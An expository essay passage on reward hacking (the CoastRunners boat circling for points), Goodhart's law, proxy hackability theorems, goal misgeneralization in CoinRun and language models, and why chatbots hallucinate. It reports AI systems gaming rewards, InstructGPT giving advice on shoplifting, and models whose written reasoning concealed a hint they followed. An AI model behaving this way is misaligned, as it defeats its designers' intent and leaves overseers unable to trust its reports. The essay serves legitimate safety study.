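The training code shifts the weights in the direction that raises the average reward. Here the average rises by 80 points for every percentage point added to *q*, so training pushes *q* towards 1 until the boat circles in every run. The game awards the points that its programmers chose, and the training code adds them up and adjusts the weights correctly, so there is no bug in this process. If each run lasted only 120 seconds, circling would earn 3,600 points, and the same code would train the boat to race.

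The boat would earn more points by circling for 480 seconds and then finishing the race (14,400 + 10,000 = 24,400) than by circling for the whole run. Training might never produce this behaviour, because it can strengthen only what the boat tries, and a boat that has learned to circle seldom leaves the lagoon.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as an example of *reward shaping*, which means giving a system some reward on the way to its goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most unless the extra reward is "potential-based", which roughly means that it depends on changes in the boat's position, such as its distance from the finish. The boat can score on every lap because the targets reappear. With a potential-based reward, it would gain points by advancing and lose the same number by going back, so a full circle would earn nothing.

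### From Wiener to Goodhart's law

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) raised this worry long before the boat, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He considered a machine that learns from war games when to launch weapons. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, he warned, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the nation's survival. He also gave a more ordinary example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from his son's employer after the factory's machinery kills the son. Wiener advised people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one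 they actually had, especially if they could not stop the machine in time.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned warnings of this kind into a list of research problems. It grouped reward hacking with harmful side effects because both come from a wrong objective function. It put problems such as distribution shift in a separate category because they can arise during learning even if the objective is right.

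Economists and social scientists call a similar problem *Goodhart's law*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People who play CoastRunners hit targets as they race around the course, so among them a high score probably went with good racing, but the two stopped going together when training started to push the score up.

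*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant of four ways this can happen. The proxy may be imperfect, so a basketball team that drafts players by height alone will miss some of the best ones. Raising the proxy may do nothing for the goal because the proxy does not cause the goal. People may also game the proxy on purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. The boat best fits the fourth way, *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation goes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal were related. Ordinary players do not spend a whole race in the lagoon, so their scores were no guide to what happens there.

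Over-optimising a measure may be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. The harmful form becomes more likely if very large discrepancies are rare but not vanishingly so. Their rarity offers little protection, because optimisation selects for high scores and a large discrepancy is one way to get them.

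The harm can also take time to appear. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, while the proxy kept rising. Designers who tested such a system before the collapse would have found nothing wrong.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues also asked whether designers could choose a proxy that is safe to optimise. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its value *J* is the total reward it earns on average. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

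*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the functions are *unhackable*, and no improvement by the proxy can make things worse by the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic (1 point) above cleaning both other rooms (0 points), whereas the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

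Random behaviour makes even the better proxy hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, gets 0.5 a day from the proxy, which matches its true value. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day gets 0 from the proxy, though its true value is 1.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all the policies in it identically or at least one of them assigns them all the same value. So a proxy that ranks these policies differently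 from the true reward is either hackable or useless for choosing among them.

The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which value rises fastest. Unless two reward functions share that direction, some small change in how often the policy takes each action raises value under one and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not prevent this, because they still include an open set, which leaves room for small changes in every direction.

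The result changes if the robot has only finitely many policies, for example because it never acts at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that there is then an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that their proof needs one more condition, to rule out the special case where the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) all lie on a single line. It also shows that a system that plans with an imperfect model of its environment can have the same problem even with a correct reward, since errors in the model can also reverse the ranking of policies.

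The theorem does not show that training will find the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite an empirical study in which optimising a proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. Their definition also counts cases that are no cause for concern. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, but training is unlikely to produce one.

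*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a narrower definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward, relative to some reference policy, but the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy by the true reward. If human play is the reference and circling earns the most points, the CoastRunners score is hackable by this definition too, since people usually finish the race.

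### Who made the mistake

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the boat and gives "AI" as the main cause. OpenAI wrote "We assumed" in its own account, which seems the better diagnosis, because the researchers wrongly believed that the score would reflect racing. Explaining what the boat did doesn't require attributing a false belief to it.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that responsibility for what AI systems do should be traced through human intentions. Somebody must choose an objective before any learning starts, and other people choose the training data, the setting where the system operates and the requests it receives. Hilbert compares a developer to the maker of a die, who decides how many sides it has and how it is balanced but not which number comes up. Developers do not intend each output, but they answer for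 the kinds of harm they could have foreseen. One of Hilbert's examples is an American health-care algorithm that gave sick Black patients less access to extra care than White patients. Its designers had used past spending as a proxy for how much care people needed.

On this view, designers are still responsible for a system's output when the system hacks its reward. Hilbert even holds that people bear more responsibility for specifying a goal if the system does something unexpected in pursuit of it.

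Hilbert is right that the reward came from people, but his argument concerns liability, which can exist without a mistake. The owner of a wild animal may have to pay for the damage it does despite taking every sensible precaution. Designers can also make a mistake without being much to blame for it. OpenAI's researchers chose the wrong reward, but it would have been hard to predict from the rules of the game that the boat would circle in the lagoon. Wiener thought that learning machines could go beyond their designers' limitations, and that people might understand a machine's strategy only after it was too late to intervene. Now that OpenAI has published the result, anyone who rewards a racing boat for hitting targets has less of an excuse.

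It also matters whether anything serious went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined an accident as a case where a system built for some task "produced harmful and unexpected results" (quoted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, 2024). The circling was unexpected, but OpenAI called it "harmless and amusing", so it was not an accident in this sense. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, for catastrophes, an initial failure, its spread and the failure of safeguards each need separate evidence.

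A mismatch of goals alone therefore doesn't establish a consequential defect. In the invented example with 120-second runs, the designers want a fast boat and the score still counts targets, but training produces a boat that races. The ideal and design specifications differ without any visible effect. The mismatch is still worth knowing about, because it could matter if somebody later lengthens the runs.

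### Whether the boat did what it was told

People often say that in such cases the system did what it was told. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse's summary of the theorem for an online forum, describes an AI system that "is told to" optimise a proxy. Hilbert compares learning from an objective to working as an employee who has targets to meet and is "still following orders". The saying is useful in one way, since it correctly suggests that the hardware and code worked.

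In a typical set-up, the network receives the state of the game and outputs steering commands, while the score goes to the training code, which uses it to adjust the network's weights. The network need not receive the score. If someone made every target worthless after training, the boat would keep circling, whereas an employee who heard that the targets no longer counted could stop chasing them.

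The same reward can also lead to different behaviour, because training strengthens whatever has earned points. In the invented example, a boat that never happened to enter the lagoon during training would learn to race. If the reward were an order, it is hard to see how both boats could have obeyed it. If the order was to score as many points as possible, neither boat obeyed it, because both scored fewer than the 24,400 points available.

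The saying fits better when a system is given a statement of its goal. Some planning programs take a reward function as input and calculate the best route according to it. Chatbots receive written requests, but a system that can state what people wanted may still exploit its reward.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a planning program should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than take it literally. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so her function doesn't properly account for lava, which the robot later encounters.

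The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. Let *v* be the reward Alice wrote and *w* a guess at the reward she really wants. Then

P(*v* | *w*) ∝ exp(β × *U*(*v*, *w*))

where *U*(*v*, *w*) is how well the robot would do by the standard *w* if it followed *v* in the training environment, and β reflects how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, then yields a probability for each *w*.

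Suppose the robot considers two guesses, that crossing lava carries no penalty and that it carries a penalty of 100. The training map had no lava, so Alice's reward would have worked equally well under either guess. The reward is therefore no evidence for one over the other, and if each guess started with a probability of 50 per cent, it stays there. The robot then plans for the worst case. If every step carries a penalty of 1, a direct route of 6 steps across the lava could total 106, while a detour of 10 steps totals 10, so the robot takes the detour. A robot that treated the missing penalty as zero would have gone straight across.

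In simulations on maps that were 5 per cent lava, robots that used this method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method helped even when the robots had only raw measurements of the ground, with no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake some lava for a target, which misled the literal robots. The method did worse because it had to infer Alice's wishes from routes planned on the sorted map, which made it harder to find a reward that fitted them and to judge how uncertain that reward was.

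Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled another test on the racing boat. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training but later gave different readings for some, just as a boat can score points without winning the race. The robots that used the method mostly avoided the squares where the readings differed and went to targets where they matched.

However, the method might not have helped the real boat. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the assumption that the designer chose a roughly suitable reward for the training environment. OpenAI trained its boat in the game that contained the lagoon. A program that made this assumption and calculated that the score favours circling there would infer that the designers probably wanted circling. To avoid this, it would need information that they had pictured an ordinary race.

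An *assistance game* extends the idea from a written reward to everything a person does. The person and the machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The machine has to learn them from the person's instructions, choices and corrections. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the machine asks first, and the user approves the action only when it is good, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by asking.

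Such a machine can be wrong in a way that the boat need not be, because it acts on an estimate of what somebody wants, and that estimate can be false. If the machine is certain that an action is worth 10 when the user would hate it, asking has no expected benefit by its estimate, so it will go ahead if asking takes any time. OpenAI gave a similar example when it suggested inferring a "common sense" reward from many games. A system that had learned from racing games with small penalties for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road is unimportant where the stakes are high. Like the false conclusions of Turing's induction machine, this could happen without any fault in the code. Somebody who thinks that error requires caring about the truth will still deny that the machine made a mistake, but can hardly deny that its estimate of what the user wanted was wrong.

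Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. A robot that plans for the worst avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, even a giant pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer more questions. The method also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates the robot considers. If the robot only adds up amounts of red, green and blue in each square, it may have no formula that expresses Alice's dislike of lava, and more evidence could make it confident in a wrong one. Their model of the designer's errors is also simple, while real designers may be biased in systematic ways.

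A deeper objection is that both this approach and assistance games assume that people have goals for the machine to discover. *Embedded Agency* lists "We don't know what we want" among the obstacles to giving machines our values. If Alice has no settled preference about some new situation, a confident estimate of her preference would be mistaken, because there is no settled preference to estimate.

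Even a good estimate of what people want is still a proxy when a machine optimises it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using these rewards only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and checking the policy before deploying it.

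## A game agent that runs past the coin: the right reward and the wrong goal

The racing boat was trained on the wrong reward, but a system trained on the right one can also learn to do something its designers did not want if more than one behavior earns that reward during training.

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only way to earn points is to touch the coin, which is worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an *agent*, a system that chooses actions, on 100,000 levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places. It still dodged the monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored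 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment, and its trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible to their own CoinRun agent, and its average reward hardly changed. But Langosco and colleagues' agent collected the coin more often than they calculated for a player that could not see it, so the coin may have had some influence.

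Changing the training levels greatly changed the agent's behaviour, even though the reward stayed the same. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the levels, the agent went for the moved coin much more often, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then collect coins anywhere in the level.

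### Competence at the wrong task

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization has three conditions. In the new situation, the system must be able to do the intended task, must not do it, and must instead do some other task well. They provisionally count a system as able to do a task if a little extra training, or a better prompt, would quickly get it to do the task well. A "goal" in their sense is just a task that the system does well, so the system need not represent the goal or desire it.

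One of their examples is an agent in a three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gains points for each correct visit, loses points for each wrong one, and receives its past rewards as an input. In training, another player often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this player with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and lost points repeatedly. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This failure was not goal misgeneralization, because the agent no longer did anything competently. The stuck agent also lost fewer points than the one that followed the anti-expert.

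Unlike the racing boat, the CoinRun agent scores badly by its own reward once the coin has moved, which is another reason to call its run a failure.

### How training chooses among the weights

A much simpler agent shows how this can happen. It can only step left or right, and it steps right if this score is positive:

score = *a* × *c* + *b*

Here *a* and *b* are weights, and *c* is 0.1 if the coin is to the right and −0.1 if it is to the left. The value of *c* is small because a coin takes up little of the screen. In training the coin is always to the right, so an agent with *a* = 10 and *b* = 0 gets a score of 1, as does an agent with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and both collect every coin. If the coin is to the left, the first agent's score is −1 and the second's is still 1, so only the first turns towards the coin.

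Both agents earn the same reward, so which one training produces depends on how it adjusts the weights. Suppose both weights start at 0, and each time a step to the right pays off, training raises each weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies. That signal is 0.1 for *a* and a constant 1 for *b*, so *b* grows ten times as fast and reaches 1 when *a* is only 0.1. The score is then 1.01 with the coin to the right and 0.99 with the coin to the left, and the agent steps right in both cases. Researchers call a tendency of a model or training method to favour one solution over another that earns the same reward an *inductive bias*.

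This also suggests why moving the coin in a few training levels can matter so much. An agent that always steps right loses points in levels where the coin is to the left. For the agent to get both kinds of level right, *a* must be more than ten times *b*, and training now tends to push the weights that way.

Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a substitute goal when it is easier to detect than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

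Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things. If they had never considered which it should seek, neither choice would clearly be wrong.

A system's own actions can also cause a distribution shift. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a small world where trees grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilful, it usually cut down all the trees and then got almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing.

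More varied training helps only with variation that someone thought to include. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also describes a problem with training for a high average reward. If one level in a thousand has a moved coin, and an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in half of those, its average reward is 9.995 out of 10. Correcting the agent would add at most 0.005. The paper instead proposes reducing the largest expected *regret*, the shortfall from the best reward the agent could have earned. In the levels with a moved coin, the average shortfall is 5 points, so the same correction would make a large difference. Current versions of this method do not yet prevent goal misgeneralization in every case.

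### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the same ambiguity outside games. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues began with a simulated epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious, so only this difference can be estimated from early case numbers. If growth is 0.2 a day, β could be 0.3 and *D* could be 10, or β could be 1.2 and *D* could be 1. The usual equations predict that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, but only 1.5 per cent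 in the second. In the simulation, predictions that fitted the early data identically had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of *D* determined which prediction training produced.

They also built 1,000 formulas that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic data. The formulas differed in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants they used. All of them did about equally well on British people, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the formulas' performance on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Choosing the formula that did best on British people would therefore have helped little in finding a good one for the other group.

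D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on images, using the same code and data and changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, at 75.9 per cent with a spread of 0.11 points, but the researchers report substantial differences in how they performed under distribution shift.

So the model that training produces can depend on chance. In CoinRun, the behavior seems to result from a consistent tendency instead, because the agents ran to the end of the level with every random seed Langosco and colleagues used.

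Networks trained with different seeds are not copies of one another, so Floridi and colleagues' argument that copies of a program cannot dysfunction does not cover them. If 49 of these networks can handle blurred photographs and one can't, that one dysfunctions compared with the rest, even though its hardware is sound and its code is the same. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin doesn't dysfunction in this sense, because the others trained the same way do too.

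### Inner and outer alignment

*Outer alignment* means that the objective the designers train the system on matches what they want. *Inner alignment* means that the system pursues that objective. Shah and colleagues describe outer misalignment as a gap between the ideal and design specifications, as with the racing boat, and inner misalignment as a gap between the design and revealed specifications, as with the CoinRun agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both can occur together. For example, a boat trained to hit targets might circle at the same spot on a new course that had no targets there.

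*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses "inner alignment" more narrowly, applying it to *mesa-optimizers*, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one used in training. Langosco and colleagues do not claim to have found a mesa-optimizer. An agent that had only a habit of running right and avoiding obstacles could behave as theirs did.

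Whether the CoinRun agent had the right reward depends on what counts as the design specification. The game awards 10 points for reaching the coin wherever it is, which is what the designers wanted. In the training levels, though, a rule that awarded 10 points for reaching the right-hand end would have given the same rewards. Buda and colleagues judge a trained model together with its training sample, and on their view the choice of levels was part of the design and did not specify which of the two goals the agent should learn. This view puts more of the fault on the designers than the phrase "right reward" suggests.

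The CoinRun agent still differs from the network that learned to add small numbers, whose training objective did not cover 68 + 57. CoinRun's scoring rule covers moved coins, so the agent violates a written standard when it runs past one.

### One run, several goals

We might naturally say that the agent wants to reach the right-hand end and is good at it, but we could also say that it wants the coin and is bad at getting it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone cannot settle which description is right.

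They consider an observer who tries to work out what a person wants. The person's policy π states what they would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann divide it into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into actions, so that

*p*(*R*) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives.

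Their paper is about people, but the proof works for any policy, including the CoinRun agent's. Each of these accounts fits everything the agent does:

| What the agent wants | How it acts on this |
|---|---|
| To reach the right-hand end | Competently |
| To get the coin | Badly, because it always heads for the place where coins used to be |
| To avoid the right-hand end | As badly as possible, because it does the opposite of what would help |
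| Nothing | It runs right anyway |

On all four accounts, the run failed by the designers' intention and by the game's scoring rule. They differ on whether the agent also failed by a standard of its own. If it wanted the coin, it made a mistake, much like a man who looks for his keys in their usual drawer when they are somewhere else. If it wanted to reach the end, it succeeded, and if it wanted nothing, it had no goal of its own that it could fail to reach.

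The term "goal misgeneralization" favours the first account, because Shah and colleagues define a goal as something the behaviour achieves well. This convention helps engineers describe what a system will do, but it can't show that the agent made no mistake of its own, because it rules out incompetent pursuit of the coin by definition.

### Simplicity, experiments and a look inside

Choosing the simplest account may not rule out the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given account. Once there is a program for the agent's policy, adding "and it wants nothing" takes very little code. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes little code, so an account in which the agent wants to reach the end is about as simple as one in which it wants to avoid it. They argue, without proving it, that a sensible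 account of what a person wants is more complex than these contrived ones.

That last step is open to doubt. If a person's brain does work out actions from stored goals, the shortest program for the person's behaviour might contain those goals, and the account with no wants would then be no shorter. But the reversed account would still be about as short as the original. For CoinRun, simplicity probably favours saying that the agent wants to reach the end over saying that it wants the coin and looks in the wrong place, but it gives no clear reason to say that the agent wants anything.

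Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's wants must share *normative assumptions*, for instance about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal misgeneralization relies on the assumption that an agent pursuing a goal takes the shortest path, apart from random slips. The test compares how likely a path would be for such an agent with how likely it would be for a mechanism that only reacts to what is in front of it. On a small grid, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.0674 for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost. The test therefore leaves out the possibility that an agent wants the moved goal but consistently goes to the old place.

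Experiments can still rule out particular accounts of an agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of CoinRun passable to test whether their agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. An agent that wanted to be at the wall, and was good at getting there, would have stopped. In the anti-expert experiment, someone who wanted to visit the spheres in the right order and had trusted a bad guide would have stopped following it after a few penalties, but the agent kept following.

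It is always possible to say that the agent wants the right order but is very bad at learning from penalties. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows for this, since it assumes an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. But if an agent never turns towards the coin and does just as well when it can't see the coin, saying that it wants the coin doesn't help predict or explain what it does. This seems a good reason to drop the description, though it isn't a proof.

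The remaining option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and matching his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out that she probably has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confident manner has convinced her that he will. She would choose the same move by a different procedure in each case, so someone who could read the procedure could tell which she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest. With a neural network, working out what the parts mean raises the same problem as working out what a frog's visual signal stands for.

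Langosco and colleagues looked inside their agent, which has two parts. The *actor* chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward lies ahead, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This is evidence against saying that the agent wanted the coin.

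The agent's actor and critic don't reveal a single goal, however. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so by that estimate the actor made a mistake when it ran through the wall and kept going. The agent therefore arguably erred by an internal standard, but that standard was already wrong about where the reward was.

### The same failure in language models

Language models can fail in a similar way without any change to their weights. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher a prompt containing ten examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. When the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

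Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Its training may have contained few harmful questions, so that always giving an informative answer earned good ratings. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice when they saw it, in which case the training rewarded the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues leave open which of these happened, and a bad answer alone isn't enough to tell.

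*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close counterpart of CoinRun, in which language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A. Rewarding A was correct for every question, but the models learned to go by the answer's position, and the effect carried over to data they had not been trained on.

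A language model can also write out its reasoning, which might show what rule it is following, but the evidence on this is mixed. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment in which every example in the prompt had A as its answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent, and the models argued for A without mentioning the pattern. The paper also cites Young (2026), who gave reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model followed the hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint but its answer did not.

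*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with a broader effect, in which further training on a narrow subject makes a language model misbehave on many others. In some of these experiments the training material was harmful advice, so the models were not trained on the right objective. The mechanism may still be similar, because the training examples fit both giving bad advice on one subject and behaving badly in general. The paper also cites Qi and colleagues' 2023 finding that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety training, which is closer to the CoinRun case.

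It is unclear how common goal misgeneralization is in systems that people use. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. The agent that followed the anti-expert is an exception, because other researchers had trained it for a different purpose.

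## A chatbot that states falsehoods

A language model can also fail at a short, clear question with only one right answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, to give the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

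People call such outputs *hallucinations*, a term that Kalai and colleagues use for plausible falsehoods. They can cause harm. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited non-existent cases they believed were real.

### Three wrong birthdays

All three dates are false, so they are errors of conclusion in Turing's sense. Even someone who had never heard of Kalai could tell that at least two were wrong, because a person has only one birthday.

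The answer changes if the standard is how likely the text is. *Pretraining*, the first stage of a language model's training, adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to the text in a very large collection. The loss for a passage *x* is −ln *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the collection never mentions a certain person's birthday. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss when the true date turns up in new text will be ln 365, or about 5.9. If it puts 90 per cent on one arbitrary date and divides the rest evenly among the others, its expected loss will be about 8.2. Pretraining therefore favours the even spread. A model that spreads its probability this way and then picks a date at random will almost always state a falsehood, but by this standard any other date is as good an answer as the true one.

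The user wanted the date if the model could give it reliably, and presumably wanted to be told if it could not. The changing answers are good evidence that it could not, so giving any date went against the request, even if one happened to be right. But a novelist who needed a birthday for a minor character could have used any of the three.

### Why training on text produces falsehoods

Some falsehoods come from the training text, which contains many. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a *base model*, one that has only been through pretraining, would state falsehoods even if its training text contained none.

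Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text, and so are valid, while the other half are errors picked at random. Any base model can take this test if we count it as judging a statement valid whenever it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

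error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, *m* is the share of the test it gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor *calibration* as the difference between how often the model produces statements it judges valid and how often those statements occur in the source.

For an unknown birthday, there is one valid date and 364 errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. This is correct for all the errors and wrong for the valid date, so *m* is ½. Since it classifies no date as valid, δ is 0. The error rate must therefore be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

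A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know". But if the source usually gives dates, this would make δ large, and pretraining tends to reduce δ because whenever it is not 0, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of the statements it classifies as valid up or down.

To estimate how many birthdays a model will have to guess, Kalai and colleagues use Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The next bird then has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to give false answers to at least 20 per cent of birthday questions. The model may well remember the facts that appeared once, but they indicate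 how many other birthdays the text left out.

The figure of 20 per cent is approximate, because the full theorem subtracts some corrections. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed rate is about 18 per cent with 100 million training examples and less than 8 per cent with a million. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of, say, people's native languages when the text mentions their nationality.

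Other falsehoods are not caused by missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives words in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

The theorem does not show that chatbots must state falsehoods, because a chatbot can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that one could build a system that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and that outputs "I don't know" to everything else. A classifier that has to label every animal "wolf" or "husky" lacks this option, so it cannot avoid some errors if its information is poor.

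### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further so that it behaves as they want, a stage called *post-training*. They often aim to reduce falsehoods, among other things. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this and similar methods reduce some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They blame the remaining ones partly on how developers test their models.

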